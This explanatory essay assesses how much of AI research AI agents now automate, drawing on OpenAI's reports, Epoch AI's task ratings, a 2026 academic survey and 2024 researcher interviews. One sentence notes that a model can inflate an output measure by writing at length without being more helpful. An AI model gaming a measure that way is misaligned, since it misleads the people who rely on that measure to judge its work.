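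By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June the figure had been below one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 eight-hour days equal 24.8 agent-hours, which four agents could supply by each running for a little over six hours. The 3.1 figure counts running time, including failed attempts, so it doesn't mean the agents did three times as much research as the people.

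OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

| Phase | What it covers | What OpenAI reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue and fund | High-level planning was a minimal share of agents' output in August |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Grew between January and August |
| Build | Code and datasets | Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and grew |
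| Run | Training runs, hardware and serving models to users | Monitoring of runs grew notably |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and outside work | Grew; agents completed 58% of tasks unaided in August to October |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Grew; agents completed 69% of tasks unaided in August to October |

The success rates come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which reports on a later update. Output measures use, but a model can raise it by writing at length without being more helpful. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, which is a stronger sign that people rely on agents, at least for fixing technical faults.

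Over the six months before the September report, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents succeeded without help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

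In October, agents at OpenAI did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which may or may not be as fast as METR's trend. But they could only handle much shorter tasks than agents in METR's tests. They completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while Opus 4.6 completed half of METR's 12-hour tasks in February.

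In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam also argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. Naam seems right that the forecasts overstate ability, but the claim about growth is less secure because researchers choose what to delegate. If they give better agents harder and vaguer tasks, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than ability does. The data may also overstate the agents' success, because an AI classifier estimated the outcomes and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Exploratory tasks were probably left out more often than debugging tasks.

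OpenAI's other main measure is the number of experiments per researcher who runs any, which reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. More processors let a researcher run more experiments even without agents, so the record doesn't establish how much the agents contributed. Comparing teams that had the same computing power but used agents to different degrees would give a better estimate.

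The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if that is roughly true of the tasks they had in mind, the overall speedup was evidently much smaller. People still controlled the process, and most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant.

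### Epoch AI's task list and the May survey

OpenAI took its six phases from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its description of a computer scientist's work is too vague to track automation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore listed more than 60 tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company and rated how far current AI automates each one.

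| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for instance for looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the task with little or no human involvement |

On this scale, OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks would mostly earn a 3 or a 4. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and they come from a few people's judgment instead of records of use. Their main advantage is detail, because a single rating for "running experiments" would hide differences between tasks. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

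Kong and colleagues' May 2026 survey of academic research gives a third view, with findings that are uneven across stages.

- Ideas: on one benchmark, many models scored above 0.6 for novelty but below 0.5 for feasibility. Ideas from different prompts also tended to cluster in a few areas.
- Literature: this is one of the fastest-maturing stages, but ScholarCopilot, a writing assistant, chose the right citation first only 40.1% of the time.
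- Code: the best systems fixed over 76% of the problems in a standard software test and 23% in a harder version. On new machine-learning research code, the best model got 37.3% right, and 58.6% of the errors were programs that ran but did the wrong thing.
- Figures: AI handles plots drawn from data better than diagrams of methods.
- Writing: one system's papers scored 5.36 on ICLR's scale, against an average of 5.69 for accepted papers.
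- Review: AI comments improved human reviews in 89% of cases in the ICLR trial, but AI reviewers working alone were lenient and easy to manipulate.

The three accounts agree that research includes more than the work that is easiest to measure. Epoch AI built its list because benchmarks miss tasks such as coordinating several projects without a clear criterion for success. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI systems are improving faster at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to run. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

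Kong and colleagues' survey and OpenAI's results differ most on analysis. Kong and colleagues consider AI unreliable at picking out meaningful trends and explaining failures, yet OpenAI's agents did better at analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). Both may be right, because OpenAI's category probably includes a lot of routine work, such as summarising a run. Kosmos showed a similar split, doing well at calculation and badly at interpretation. The dates matter too, because many of the survey's scores come from models released in 2025, and OpenAI's success rate on its longest tasks nearly tripled in the seven months to October 2026.

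### What researchers expected in 2024

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The table compares these expectations with OpenAI's 2026 figures, though the categories match only roughly.

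| Work | Expected in 2024 | OpenAI's agents in 2026, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Easier to automate | 79% |
| Writing prototype code | Easier | 43% for building research infrastructure |
| Organising training on many machines | Unclear | 35% for launching runs |
| Making systems efficient | Unclear | 25% for the code that serves models to users |
| Analysing results | Harder | 58% |
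| Choosing research directions | Harder | No rate given; planning was a minimal share of output |

The interviewed researchers were right about monitoring and research directions, and had good reason to be unsure about the two middle rows. Analysis is the surprise, though a smaller one if by "analysis" they meant deciding whether a result confirms a hypothesis, which is how Owen describes the task.

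The interviewees disagreed more about speed. Two expected agents to implement experiments from a plain description within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest gains, and one of the eight called a 20–50% rise in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. OpenAI's research intern arrived after two years and does much of what the optimists described, with frequent help. The main obstacles are still the ones the interviewees named, including reliability, open-ended planning and novelty.

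### Evidence from other sciences

Nearly all of these measurements of speed come from AI research, because the experiments run on computers, the companies keep records of what their agents do, and many results can be scored automatically. Even within that field, benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide little information about how researchers generate and rank ideas, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Kong and colleagues add that most benchmarks for research cover machine learning and language processing, while chemistry, biology and medicine have other standards of evidence.

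Other sciences have individual results, such as the Ginkgo and Chalmers experiments, but no test that anyone has repeated each year with new models. The closest thing to a trend is OpenAI's (2026) estimate, from a sample of ChatGPT conversations, that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million during 2025, or about 47%. The increase could mean that more scientists and students were asking or that the same ones were asking more, and it doesn't measure what they accomplished.

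An OpenAI paper on GPT-5 in science, quoted in Briefly's *GPT-5 is speeding up scientific research*, found that the model could shorten parts of the work for experts but did not run projects autonomously. Current models are a later generation and would probably do more of the reading, planning and analysis. A four-month doubling time does not apply to a biology laboratory, though, because cultures take as long to grow as before.

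Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track how researchers divide their time and to run randomised trials comparing work done with and without AI. A biology department could do both, and its records would show whether the hours agents save on reading and analysis go into more experiments or into checking what the agents wrote.
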